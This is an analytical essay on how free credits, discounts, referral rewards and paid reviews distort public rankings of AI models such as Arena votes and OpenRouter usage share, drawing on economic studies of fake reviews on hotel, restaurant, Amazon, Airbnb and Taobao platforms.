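# How subsidies and paid promotion distort public judgments of AI models

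## How the public judges AI models and where money enters

Community signals are public measures of AI models that websites build from the behaviour or opinions of many users. They include votes on comparison leaderboards, rankings by usage, posts and reviews, and the stars and download counts on sites that host software. People who cannot test dozens of models use these measures to choose one, and journalists, investors and model developers follow them too.

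Makers can also pay to influence community signals. They can hand out free credits, cut prices for a month, reward users for bringing in friends, pay a video creator for a demonstration, or organise votes. Distortion is the part of a community signal that comes from such incentives rather than from how good or safe the model is.

### Four kinds of signal

Blind pairwise votes come mainly from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, later votes do not count towards the official ranking, and anyone may vote as often as they like. Readers take the ranking to show which models people prefer in ordinary use. Model makers use the votes to compare unreleased versions, and they also buy evaluations from Arena.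 Sacra, a private-company research firm, put Arena's traffic at 10 million monthly visitors in June 2026. According to Arena (2026), its text leaderboard alone was based on 9,241,799 votes across 427 models on 22 November 2026.

Usage share is a model's fraction of all the tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) that a platform processes. The figures people quote most come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. OpenRouter's *Daily token totals for top 50 models* counts both the tokens users send and the tokens the model returns. Each maker uses its own software to split text into tokens, so token counts for models from different makers are not strictly comparable. The ranking lists free versions of models as separate entries.

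OpenRouter says its *LLM Rankings* page shows "which AI models developers actually use", and investors read it that way. In the post *State of AI*, Aubakirova and Midha (2025), of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that the data give a fuller picture of competition than benchmark leaderboards do. The investor Tomasz Tunguz used them to chart the rise of models with downloadable weights, but noted that OpenRouter is not the whole AI economy. Newspapers sometimes omit that caveat. In *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, Chu (2026) reported OpenRouter's total for one October week, 172 trillion tokens, as the worldwide total for AI models. The real total is far larger. By Aubakirova and Midha's figures, OpenRouter handled a little over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, when OpenAI's own developer service had recently averaged about 8.6 trillion.

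Users, journalists and video creators publish posts and reviews on social networks, forums and app stores. Readers take these as reports of experience. Unlike votes, posts and reviews give reasons, and they reach people who have never opened a leaderboard. Readers usually cannot tell whether the writer received anything for praising a model.

Stars and downloads matter most for models and tools that people can run themselves. On GitHub, where programmers share code, anyone with an account can star a project with one click. Hugging Face, the main library of downloadable models, counts how often people and programs download each one. Developers choosing a tool take high counts as a sign that others have found it reliable, and investors take them as a sign of demand, although neither count measures whether people liked the model after using it.

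### How votes become ranks

Arena converts votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each model A receives a rating R_A, and the fitting procedure chooses the ratings that best account for all the votes together. On the 400-point scale that Arena shares with chess, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

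A model's expected win rate against another depends only on the gap between their ratings. A 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss, a 100-point lead means 64% wins, and a 15-point lead means about 52%. Near even odds, one extra percentage point of wins corresponds to about seven rating points.

The gaps at the top of the ranking are small. The scores, margins of error and vote counts below come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), for the week to 22 November 2026. The last column applies the formula to these figures. The words in brackets after the models' names show how much effort each model was set to spend on an answer.

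| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Leader's expected wins against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ±10 | 4,262 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ±5 | 27,193 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | 1513 ±9 | 5,555 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 ±6 | 16,158 | 52% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1506 ±6 | 18,286 | 53% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ±4 | 45,315 | 53% |
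| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1503 ±9 | 5,216 | 53% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ±3 | 84,188 | 53% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1503 ±5 | 22,408 | 53% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ±4 | 64,074 | 54% |

The first-place model leads the tenth by 26 points, so it would lose to the tenth 46 times in a hundred. Eleven weeks earlier, the top ten spanned only 15 points, according to the edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) for the week ending 6 September.

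Many of these ranks are also uncertain. Arena now publishes a rank spread beside each rank, showing the best and worst places a model could hold given the margins of error in all the models' scores. A model's best place is one plus the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above its highest. Its worst place is one plus the number of models whose highest plausible score is above its lowest. In the November figures, Gemini 4 Neon was listed third but could be anywhere from first to tenth or below. News reports and advertisements tend to give only the single rank.

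The gaps are so narrow that a small shift in votes can move a model several places. If a model is level with its opponents and two votes in every hundred switch to it, its win rate rises from 50% to 52%, which is worth about 14 points. In the table above, that would lift the tenth model to third.

### What goes into a signal

Any community signal can be written as a sum:

observed signal = quality + who took part + effect of the incentive + noise

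Quality is what the signal would show if everyone the model is meant for had tried it and judged it carefully. The other three terms are reasons the published number differs from that. Adding the terms helps separate these effects, but the sum is not a law, because the terms can interact. For example, a reward may work better on some groups than on others.

The term for who took part covers the effect of the crowd's makeup, which is present even when nobody pays anyone. The best measurement of this effect is in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) by Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, who work for Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid studies. They had 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain compare 28 models in blind pairs. Participants chose their own topics and had to exchange at least three messages before judging. A model's rank within an age group differed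 from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, against 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55; in Britain it fell from second to tenth. Prolific sells the kind of balanced sample that the paper recommends, but the researchers have released their data, so others can check the result. People decide for themselves whether to take part in Arena, and if they are younger than the general public, its ranking will lean towards what younger people like.

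The questions people ask also affect models' scores. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the site has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into blind comparisons since March 2026 and has counted those votes since 12 May. The added comparisons have longer and harder prompts and involve more programming. Including them shifted scores slightly, though no model had changed.

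Noise is the error that comes from having a limited number of votes. Arena lists a model once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). A thousand votes still leave a margin of roughly 20 points either way, which is most of the range of scores in the top ten. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) warns that Bradley-Terry ratings can make a newcomer look stronger than it is when some models have had far more comparisons than others. It favors Glicko, a rating system from competitive gaming. Arena does show new and leading models more often, but says it reweights the votes so that uneven sampling does not bias the scores. Reweighting can remove that bias, but only more votes can narrow the margin around a model that has few.

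However, collecting more votes doesn't correct for who votes or what incentives they have. A million votes from people with a reason to favour one model will produce a very precise but incorrect result.

The effect of the incentive is the part of the signal that would be absent without the reward, except for what people learned about the model because of the reward. It includes any shift caused by the reward drawing in an unusual crowd, so that shift isn't counted under who took part. Arena already handles some unwanted influences in much this way. In votes from converted chats, it found an advantage for the answer on the left and for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. It added a term to the Bradley-Terry fit to absorb each bias. That worked because Arena knows which answer was on the left for every vote, but it has no such record of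 who received a gift card.

### Three ways in

An incentive can change who takes part. In an invented case, 60% of younger voters and 45% of older voters prefer model A to model B. With equal numbers of each, A wins 52.5% of the votes. If A's maker runs a referral campaign among students and the crowd becomes four-fifths young, A wins 57%. Its score rises by about 32 rating points, more than the gap between first and tenth place, although no voter has changed their mind. OpenRouter's usage statistics are a mild real example. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenRouter offers a discount to users who let it analyse their prompts. Its figures on what people use models for therefore describe the users who accepted the discount.

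Money can also change what people say. A reviewer who received a year of free access may leave out the faults, and someone who is paid per vote may vote without reading the answers. Blind voting helps with the first problem, because voters who cannot tell the models apart cannot favour the sponsor. It does not prevent careless voting, and it does not cover posts and reviews, whose writers know which model they are judging.

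The third route is to change how much each person counts. Usage share weights people by their tokens, so one developer who leaves a program running all night on free credits can outweigh thousands who ask a question a day. The choice of weights matters even without a promotion. OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). A longer report for the same outlet, *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (Liu, 2026), gives figures for both tokens and spending. A cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek came first by volume, with 65 trillion tokens. In coding, which made up 16.2% of all spending on the platform, the same model came sixth with 5.2% of the money, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 22%. A temporary price cut raises a model's share of tokens relative to its share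 of spending, because users can run more tokens for the same budget.

### Subsidies that inform and subsidies that distort

A subsidy is free credits, free access or a temporary discount. A signal that rises after a subsidy has not necessarily become less accurate. Suppose a maker gives every developer $50 of credits. One developer tries the model on her own code, finds that it fixes bugs her usual model misses, and keeps paying for it after the credits run out. The model's usage share rises because she learned something about it. Another developer spends the credits on a bulk job that any model could have done, then leaves. This raises usage share by the same amount, although neither the model's quality nor anyone's knowledge of it has changed, and that month's ranking adds the two increases together.

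A sharp fall in use after an offer ends is good evidence that the subsidy distorted people's judgments, but continued use is weaker evidence that they learned something about the model. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the developers who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still active with it in the fifth month, while later arrivals stayed at much lower rates. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the model fitted the work. They also point out that developers build their systems around a model and then have little reason to move, so a subsidy could buy lasting use from people who would have done just as well with another model.

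Launches make usage figures even harder to interpret. Tunguz observed that new models attract large-scale testing and that usage then surges. Tencent released Hy4 Flash on 16 November 2026, and by Liu's figures it ranked fourth on OpenRouter that week, with 10.2 trillion tokens. When a launch coincides with a discount, readers cannot tell from the usage chart alone how much of the usage comes from curiosity and how much from the lower price.

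There is a good case that promotion does little harm, and even some good. Without it, rankings would still favor familiar models, because people stay with what they know, and a better new model may go unnoticed until someone pays for people to try it. Free trials also cost the maker money, which it recovers only if people return, so makers of good models have the most reason to offer them. Low prices alone do not seem to make a model popular. Aubakirova and colleagues compared models on OpenRouter and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more usage. Some models priced at a few cents per million tokens had almost no users, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about $2, was among the most heavily used.

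The argument about newcomers seems right, and it is a reason not to treat all free trials as suspect. The price evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, so it understates how much a low price attracts users. It also cannot show what happens when one model becomes free for a month.

The argument from trials also depends on users being able to judge what they try. In a study by Petrova and colleagues, participants called a tie 10% of the time when asked which of two models was better overall, but 65% of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety. Either the models were about equally safe or, as Petrova and colleagues also suggest, an ordinary conversation gives people too little to go on. Most of a model's safety is what economists call a credence quality, a property that users cannot judge even after using the product.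 A month of free access can show a developer whether a model writes good code, but it will teach her much less about whether the model is safe.

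## What bought reviews do to ratings and to buyers

The longest record of how money changes public judgments comes from consumer markets. Since the early 2010s, economists have studied fake reviews of hotels, restaurants, household goods and phone apps. A fake review is one that a business writes about itself or a rival, or pays someone else to write, and presents as an ordinary customer's opinion. These markets differ from the market for AI models in important ways, but they have sales figures and long histories, which AI rankings mostly lack.

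### Hotels and restaurants

Fake reviews are hard to count because their writers imitate real ones. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, got around this by comparing two travel websites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months, so a fake review there cost at least the price of a room and left a credit card record. In October 2011 the researchers collected reviews of 2,931 hotels in medium-sized and large US cities and calculated for each hotel:

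difference = share of N-star reviews on TripAdvisor − share of N-star reviews on Expedia

The difference alone is not proof of cheating, because the two sites attract different travellers. TripAdvisor's reviewers were harsher in general, giving the average hotel 3.5 stars, compared with 4.0 on Expedia. The researchers therefore asked whether the difference was larger for hotels that had more reason to cheat, or whose neighbours did.

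The share of one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, was about 4.7 percentage points higher for hotels within half a kilometre of an independent hotel with a small owner than for isolated hotels. For the average hotel, which had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, 30 of them with one or two stars, that is about six extra bad reviews. The average hotel also had 37 five-star reviews, and independent hotels with small owners had about seven more of these than chain hotels with large owners.

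Mayzlin and colleagues explain the pattern by how much each owner could lose. A fake review helps only one hotel, but getting caught hurts all of the owner's hotels. When an executive at one Irish hotel solicited favourable reviews, TripAdvisor also removed reviews from other hotels in the same group.

The evidence of sabotage is stronger than the evidence of self-praise. Independent hotels may get extra five-star reviews on TripAdvisor because its users like them more than Expedia's customers do. I find it much harder to think of an innocent reason why TripAdvisor's users would dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door. The method measures only differences between kinds of hotel, so it cannot give the total number of fake reviews.

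*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) studied restaurant review fraud using the reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious, roughly 16% of the total. Restaurants with few or poor reviews were more likely to post fake praise of themselves, as Alabama Public Radio (2013) reported from an early version of the study. Those with more local competition were more likely to be involved in both fake praise of themselves and fake criticism of rivals. Chain restaurants, which gain little from Yelp, cheated less. The filter is an imperfect measure of fraud, since it can catch honest reviews and miss skilful fakes, but the results agree with those from hotels, which came from a quite different method.

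### Amazon sellers during and after a campaign

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studies about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were seen recruiting reviewers. Research assistants identified the products between October 2019 and June 2020 by joining private Facebook groups where the recruiting takes place. In the usual deal, a recruit bought the product on Amazon, posted a five-star review and then received a full refund through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the seller also paid a commission, averaging around $6. Because the recruits had bought the product, Amazon marked their reviews as verified purchases. Purchase verification, which made Expedia a useful benchmark for hotels, therefore does little against this scheme.

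The products' average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews each week nearly doubled. Among products whose sales the researchers could estimate, sales rose from about 16 units a week to roughly 20. Some of these sales were the recruits' own purchases. Many sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising during the campaign, so the reviews account for only part of the increase.

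Amazon's deletion of an unusually large number of reviews in March 2020 helped to separate the effects. The sellers of 74 products had begun recruiting reviewers at about that time. These products gained few reviews, and their sales rank worsened by about 22%, while the rank of similar products whose sellers had recruited at other times improved by about 16%. Seventy-four products is a small sample, but the gap disappeared when the researchers repeated the comparison as if the deletions had happened four weeks earlier or later, as expected if the reviews were the cause.

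The rise in ratings began to fade two weeks after a campaign began. After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, sales fell, ratings dropped below where they had started, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Only the products' position in Amazon's search results was still better two months later than before the campaign. Amazon eventually deleted 43% of these products' reviews, against 23% for competing products. But half of the deleted reviews had been up for at least 53 days, while half of the campaigns had lasted six days or less.

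The pattern is similar for phone apps. *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* (Gu, Cao and Fang, 2026) studied 40,570 apps and 58 million reviews from Apple's App Store in China. When an app's fake five-star reviews doubled, it tended to rise about 82 places in the rankings within a week. The effect turned negative after about a month, as Apple found and removed the reviews, and took up to six months to disappear. Fake one-star reviews were also associated with a rise, of about 68 places. Gu and colleagues suggest that readers recognised these as fake and ignored them, while the extra reviews still made the app more visible. The study was observational, so rising popularity may have attracted some of the fakes.

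Most products in the Amazon study did not have bad ratings when the researchers first saw their sellers recruiting reviewers. The average was 4.4 stars, although earlier campaigns may have raised it. Only 94 products were in their first month on the site. But almost none belonged to a well-known brand, they were newer than their competitors, and their sales had been falling. He and colleagues expected little sabotage on Amazon, because a fake bad review would require buying a rival's product at full price. Posting one on TripAdvisor cost nothing.

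### Bad products or unknown good ones?

Mayzlin and colleagues describe two economic models from 2006 that reach opposite conclusions about the effects of planted messages. In Mayzlin's model, readers cannot tell planted messages from honest ones, and makers of worse products spend more on planting them. Buyers make worse choices than they would without the manipulation, although the damage shrinks as more honest people take part.

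In a model by the economist Chrysanthos Dellarocas, makers of better products spend more on bought reviews when demand is convex in the rating, meaning each improvement brings in more customers than the last. Suppose that going from 4.0 to 4.5 stars adds ten sales a week and going from 4.5 to 5.0 adds fifty. A good product with 4.5 stars then gains more from an extra half star than a mediocre one with 4.0. Readers who understand this can learn more from the manipulated ratings than they would from honest ones. Older theories of advertising reach a similar result through repeat business, by the same reasoning as the case for free trials.

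Fake reviews on Amazon are more profitable for sellers of low-quality products. The seller gives away one unit for each review, so a product that is cheap to make is also cheap to promote, and each ordinary sale afterwards earns more. Sherry He and colleagues compare two products that both sell for $25. A fake review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales if the product costs $15 to make, and after 8.1 extra sales if it is a better version that costs $20.

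What happened after the campaigns also fits the pessimistic view. The newest products did worst. Among those listed for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than a fifth of ratings were one-star two months after it ended. If good but unknown products had been using fake reviews to get started, their ratings should have held up once real customers arrived. One-star reviews also shifted from mostly mentioning peculiarities of the product towards mentioning things that broke, stopped working or wasted money.

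Some of those one-star reviews may reflect buyers' anger over inflated expectations rather than unusually bad goods. The sample also consists of sellers who recruited semi-openly on Facebook, which a company with a good name would avoid. There is still a strong case that bought praise is a sign of poor quality for cheap household goods from unknown sellers. That may not be true of open rewards. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) cites research on the Chinese marketplace Taobao in which better sellers joined an official scheme for rewarding reviews and worse ones did not.

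### What buyers lose

In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) ran an online shopping experiment with the British consumer organisation Which? to measure the harm to buyers. Participants chose between products of differing quality, and the researchers randomly varied whether fake reviews appeared and in what form. The fake reviews led people to choose worse products, at an estimated loss of 12 cents for every dollar spent. People who already distrusted reviews lost less, and frequent online shoppers were more affected. A short lesson on fake reviews cut the loss by 44%.

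Gandhi and colleagues estimate a much smaller loss for Amazon as a whole. They used the same Facebook data as He and colleagues, so their study is not independent evidence on who cheats, but they added a survey of shoppers and a model of how sellers set prices. In the 2024 version, the net loss was about 24 cents, or 1% of the price of a typical purchase. The experiment captures only the direct effect of being misled. In the model, honest sellers also respond by cutting their prices by a median of 6 cents, while the typical seller with fake reviews charges 23 cents more. Shoppers in the survey judged fairly accurately how common fake reviews were but were poor at telling which products had them.

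In the 2025 version of their paper, Gandhi and colleagues found that most of the harm to buyers comes from believing particular false ratings. General distrust of ratings does less harm. It leads buyers to make some worse choices, but sellers who cannot rely on their ratings have to compete harder on price, which largely offsets the harm from those choices.

The effect on the platform is less settled. In the 2024 version, Amazon would lose a little revenue if it removed every fake review, but the 2025 version concludes that fakes ultimately harm the platform. But according to UCLA Anderson Review, removing fakes quietly, as Amazon does, is the most costly policy in the short run under the newer model, because it ends the inflated sales without giving shoppers any reason to trust the ratings more.

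### Reviews written by AI

Language models have made fake reviews almost free to write. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 300 British adults 25 real Amazon reviews and 25 written by OpenAI's o1 model, which they had told to write casually and include typing errors. Participants correctly identified reviews as real or fake 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance, and the language models the researchers tested did no better. People were too suspicious of positive reviews and especially bad at spotting fake negative ones.

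Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, ran reviews of San Francisco restaurants on Yelp and of camera equipment on Amazon through detection software. Readers gave fewer "useful" or "helpful" votes to the reviews flagged as AI-written, by 17% of a standard deviation on Yelp and 14% on Amazon. These results differ from those of Meng and colleagues, probably because most people who use AI to write a review don't try to hide it, whereas Meng and colleagues did. Someone running a paid campaign also has a strong reason to hide it.

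In follow-up experiments, Knight and colleagues found that people marked down any review they believed an AI had written, whether or not one had. The penalty largely disappeared when the researchers described the review as coming from a verified experience. That is reassuring about honest reviewers who use AI to help them write, but less so about fraud, since the Amazon sellers got verified-purchase labels by refunding the buyers.

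Estimates of the share of reviews written by AI are still rough. Pangram, which sells detection software, scanned 30,000 reviews of 500 bestselling products and reported the result in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*. Its count does not separate fraudulent reviews from those that honest customers wrote with a writing assistant.

AI can also spread fake reviews written by people. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* attributes this to how shopping sites' summaries select keywords, which favours the wording typical of fake reviews. It links the summaries to an average 20% improvement in sales rank for products whose reviews had low credibility grades.

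AI makes reviews cheaper to write, but the main expense for Amazon sellers who bought reviews was refunding the product, and AI does not reduce that expense. Praising an AI model on a forum requires no purchase, so cheaper writing matters more there.

### How well this carries over to AI models

The finding about who cheats applies only partly to AI companies. Training a leading model is very expensive, so its maker has a reputation to protect, as a hotel chain does. But hotel chains hold back because a fake review helps only one of their hotels, while exposure hurts them all. A high rank for one AI model can help everything its maker sells and impress investors, so both the reward and the risk grow with the size of the company. Large AI companies may therefore be less restrained than hotel chains. Small firms that build apps on someone else's model, or release lightly modified copies of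 free models, are more like independent hotels or unknown Amazon sellers, because they can enter the market cheaply and have little reputation to lose.

Close rivals are common in AI, as the narrow gaps at the top of Arena show. Attacking a competitor is also free, because anyone can post or vote without paying, as on TripAdvisor. The App Store finding that fake complaints raised an app's ranking should not apply to pairwise votes, because a vote against a model lowers its score however much attention it attracts.

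The gain from bought reviews is short-lived, but this is less reassuring for AI models than for humidifiers because new models come out so quickly. Six of the ten models at the top of Arena in November were versions of Claude. If bought praise lifts a model for a month before complaints arrive, its maker may already be promoting the successor. Some developers who adopted the model in that month will also stay because they have built their systems around it. But a maker that relies on bought praise has to pay for it again at every launch.

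AI users can often put the same question to two models for little or nothing before choosing one, whereas Amazon customers learn that a product is bad after paying for it. Bought praise for abilities that users can check should therefore mislead them less than fake reviews misled the shoppers in Akesson and colleagues' experiment. However, users cannot learn from a quick trial how a model behaves over months of work, or judge credence qualities such as safety. Amazon ratings fell after the campaigns because customers noticed that the goods were poor, but users who cannot tell that a model is unsafe will not rate it lower for that reason.

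The Amazon evidence is a poor guide to what bought praise implies about an AI model's quality. Most products in that study were things people buy once and keep for years, so their sellers had little repeat business to lose. AI companies earn most from people who keep using their models, and a small rise near the top of a ranking can bring a lot of attention. Both conditions favour the theories in which good products gain most from promotion. A paid campaign is therefore weak evidence that a model is bad at a task such as writing code. It is also no evidence that the model is safe, because those theories depend on customers eventually discovering a product's quality, which they may not do with safety.

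## How free access, gifts and referral rewards change opinions

Amazon sellers refunded their recruits in return for five stars, so other shoppers could learn little from those reviews about what the recruits thought. Many rewards, such as free access, a coupon or a meal, come with only a request for an honest opinion, or with no request. These rewards can still shift the opinions that the public sees, even when the recipients are sincere.

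People tend to return favours, so they may judge a product more kindly if its maker gave them free access or a gift. A reward can also lead people to share opinions they would otherwise have kept to themselves. And someone who earns money when others sign up has a reason to recommend a product besides liking it.

### Returning a favour

Cabral and Li (2012), in *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*, tested the first route, which economists call reciprocity, by auctioning identical USB memory sticks on eBay. The sticks sold for just under $4 on average, and the researchers offered some buyers $1 or $2 for leaving feedback. They asked for honest feedback in the listing and paid buyers regardless of what they wrote. They also varied the service, shipping some sticks at once and others two weeks late.

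After prompt shipping, all the feedback was positive, so a rebate could not improve it. Among buyers who left feedback after late shipping, 5 of the 12 offered no rebate left negative or neutral feedback, compared with 3 of the 12 offered $1 and 1 of the 11 offered $2. These groups are so small that, if rebates had no effect, chance would produce a drop as large as the one between no rebate and $2 about one time in ten. In the published version of the study, the researchers report that a rebate significantly reduced the likelihood of negative feedback after slow shipping. They conclude that sellers can buy feedback, but that it is likely to be biased.

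Reciprocity doesn't require money. Airbnb hosts and guests review each other, and until July 2014 each review appeared as soon as its writer submitted it, so the other person could reward or punish it in their own review. Airbnb then began hiding reviews until both people had written one or the time limit had passed. In an experiment, Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021, *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*) found that this change reduced retaliation and returned favours, and that ratings fell as a result.

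*Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) is a much larger study, though not an experiment. It matched US records of drug companies' payments to doctors with prescriptions under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. The data covered 279,669 doctors and 63,524 payments related to four brand-name drugs. Almost all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average.

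Doctors who had received a single meal promoting a drug prescribed it more often, relative to its alternatives, than doctors who had received none. Their odds of choosing the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin over another statin were 1.18 times as high. For the antidepressant desvenlafaxine, the odds were 2.18 times as high, and the ratios for the other two drugs studied fell in between. Doctors seldom chose these drugs, so the changes in market share were small. Rosuvastatin made up 8.8% of statin prescriptions, and multiplying the odds by 1.18 gives a share of 10.2%. The same calculation raises desvenlafaxine's share from 0.6% to 1.3%.

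DeJong and colleagues state that they found an association, not a cause. They adjusted for each doctor's specialty, practice setting and volume of prescriptions, but sales representatives may bring lunch to doctors who already like the drug. The timing does not rule this out, because the meals took place between August and December 2013 while the prescriptions came from the whole of that year. Doctors who received more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed more of the drug, but this could happen either because meals change minds or because companies spend most on their best customers. Even if the meals did raise prescribing, the sales talk that came with the food may have mattered more than gratitude.

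A gift's low price is no reason to ignore it. Doctors who accepted a $20 lunch prescribed differently from those who did not, and anyone interpreting their choices would want to know about the lunch, whether it caused the difference or was only correlated with it. The same is true of a developer who praises an AI model after receiving free credits. She may be grateful, she may have learned something by using the credits, or she may have applied for them because she already liked the model.

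### Who speaks up

The largest experiment on rewarded honest reviews also took place on Airbnb. In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin and Holtz (2022) analysed about 655,000 listings that had received bookings but no reviews. Airbnb sent a reminder to guests who had not written a review eight or nine days after leaving. For a random half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for a review of any kind. Both researchers worked at Airbnb for part of the time they were writing the paper and have held its stock, though they judged the programme unfavourably.

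The coupon raised the share of guests who left a review from 24.2% to 37.1% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 stars to 4.41. If the coupon did not change the reviews of guests who would have left one anyway, the extra reviews averaged about 4.3 stars, and roughly half of them gave five stars, compared with 63% of reviews without a coupon.

The average rating fell because satisfied guests are more likely to review without being paid. The coupon drew reviews from guests whose stays had been acceptable but not memorable. On earlier trips, these guests had given five stars about as often as other reviewers, so they were not habitually harsher. They tended to take shorter and cheaper trips, which fits the idea that a $25 coupon appeals most to people on a budget.

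A reward can therefore push an average in two directions at once. In simplified form:

change in average rating = s × (N − V) + g

V is the average opinion of the volunteers, who would have reviewed anyway, and N is that of the newcomers, who review only because of the reward. Newcomers write a share s of all reviews, and gratitude raises everyone's rating by g. When newcomers are less enthusiastic than volunteers, the first term is negative, and the average rises only if g outweighs it.

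In the Airbnb experiment, newcomers wrote about 35% of the reviews and the average rating fell by 0.07 stars. That fits a true opinion among newcomers 0.2 stars below the volunteers' if gratitude had no effect, or about 0.5 stars below if gratitude raised every rating by 0.1 stars. A fall in ratings after a reward therefore does not prove that the reward didn't make people less honest.

Among listings whose first eligible guest gave five stars, Fradkin and Holtz found that the next rating was about 0.02 stars lower where Airbnb had offered the coupon. The difference is very small, and the researchers advise caution because the comparison includes only listings that received a review. But it suggests that some guests who had a middling stay and would otherwise not have left a review gave five stars to be polite. Guests who later stayed at listings in the coupon group also spent about 1% fewer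 nights on Airbnb over the following year, which the researchers interpret as a sign of worse matches between guests and homes.

Almost two-thirds of guests in the coupon group still wrote no review, and the stays that had led to complaints remained the least likely to receive one.

The extra reviews also didn't change how many nights guests booked or how much the hosts earned. Most listings soon received reviews anyway, so the coupon brought the typical first review forward by only six days. Airbnb also displayed a star average only after three ratings, and rounded it to the nearest half star. Rewarded opinions should matter just as little for a famous AI model that thousands of people discuss on release day, but a little-known coding tool with four reviews is much more vulnerable to them.

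Free access to an AI model could lower its ratings in the same way the coupon did. A giveaway attracts people who would not have paid, perhaps because they have little use for the model, and some of them will post poor reviews. The model would then have more reviews and a lower average rating, although it had not become worse.

### Paying for detail instead of praise

On Airbnb the coupon came from the platform, so guests had little reason to feel indebted to the host. On Alibaba's marketplace Taobao, the sellers paid for feedback, but under rules they did not control. In March 2012 Taobao let sellers attach a small rebate to any item. The seller deposited the money in advance, and a computer program awarded it to buyers based on how long and detailed their comments were, whether positive or negative.

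Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2016), in *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality*, studied almost 7 million Taobao purchases from 12,857 sellers of phones, memory cards, cosmetic masks and jeans. They compared each item's results in months with and without a rebate. With a rebate, long comments became more common and the share of positive ratings fell very slightly. That share could not have risen much, because Taobao automatically entered a positive rating for every buyer who left no rating.

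Sales were about 29% higher in the months with a rebate, which the researchers equate to the effect of a roughly 9% price cut. The average cash rebate was only 1.4 yuan (about 20 US cents), so the saving can hardly explain the increase. Li and colleagues argue that buyers took the offer as a sign that the seller was confident in the goods, since a seller of poor goods would be paying for detailed complaints. Sellers did offer rebates more often in months when a larger share of their ratings was positive.

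The researchers support this reading with a 14% rise in ratings left without a comment. Buyers who wrote nothing could not collect the rebate, so they must have had another reason to buy. That reason may have been the rebate's message about quality, but a seller who introduced a rebate may also have added better photographs or an advertisement in the same month, and either would have attracted buyers who never leave comments. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem of changed photographs but think it is minor. Li had suggested this kind of scheme to Alibaba's research arm a few months before the scheme launched.

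On eBay, by contrast, Cabral and Li found that bidders offered no more for a memory stick that came with a rebate. The eBay rebates were also proportionally much larger, at a quarter to a half of the price, and came directly from the seller the buyer was judging. That probably explains why complaints became rarer on eBay but not on Taobao. The eBay sample was small, and the two markets differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. An AI company that gives out credits in the hope of praise is in the position of the eBay seller. If it wanted informative reviews, it could give the credits to an independent body to reward detailed reviews.

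### Recommending for a reward

A referral reward is cash or credit for bringing in another user. Unlike a coupon for a review, it is paid only if someone else signs up, so the adviser has a stake in that person's decision. The recommendation may still be sound, but the adviser has less reason to mention faults or a better rival.

Referral rewards change who receives recommendations as well as how many people make them. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Ryu and Feick, 2007) reports four experiments in which rewards made people more likely to recommend a product. The effect was especially large for recommendations to acquaintances rather than close friends, and for weaker brands. A referral scheme should therefore add more recommendations for an AI model that few people already like than for a popular one. Anyone who counts favourable posts would then underestimate the difference in popularity between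 the two models.

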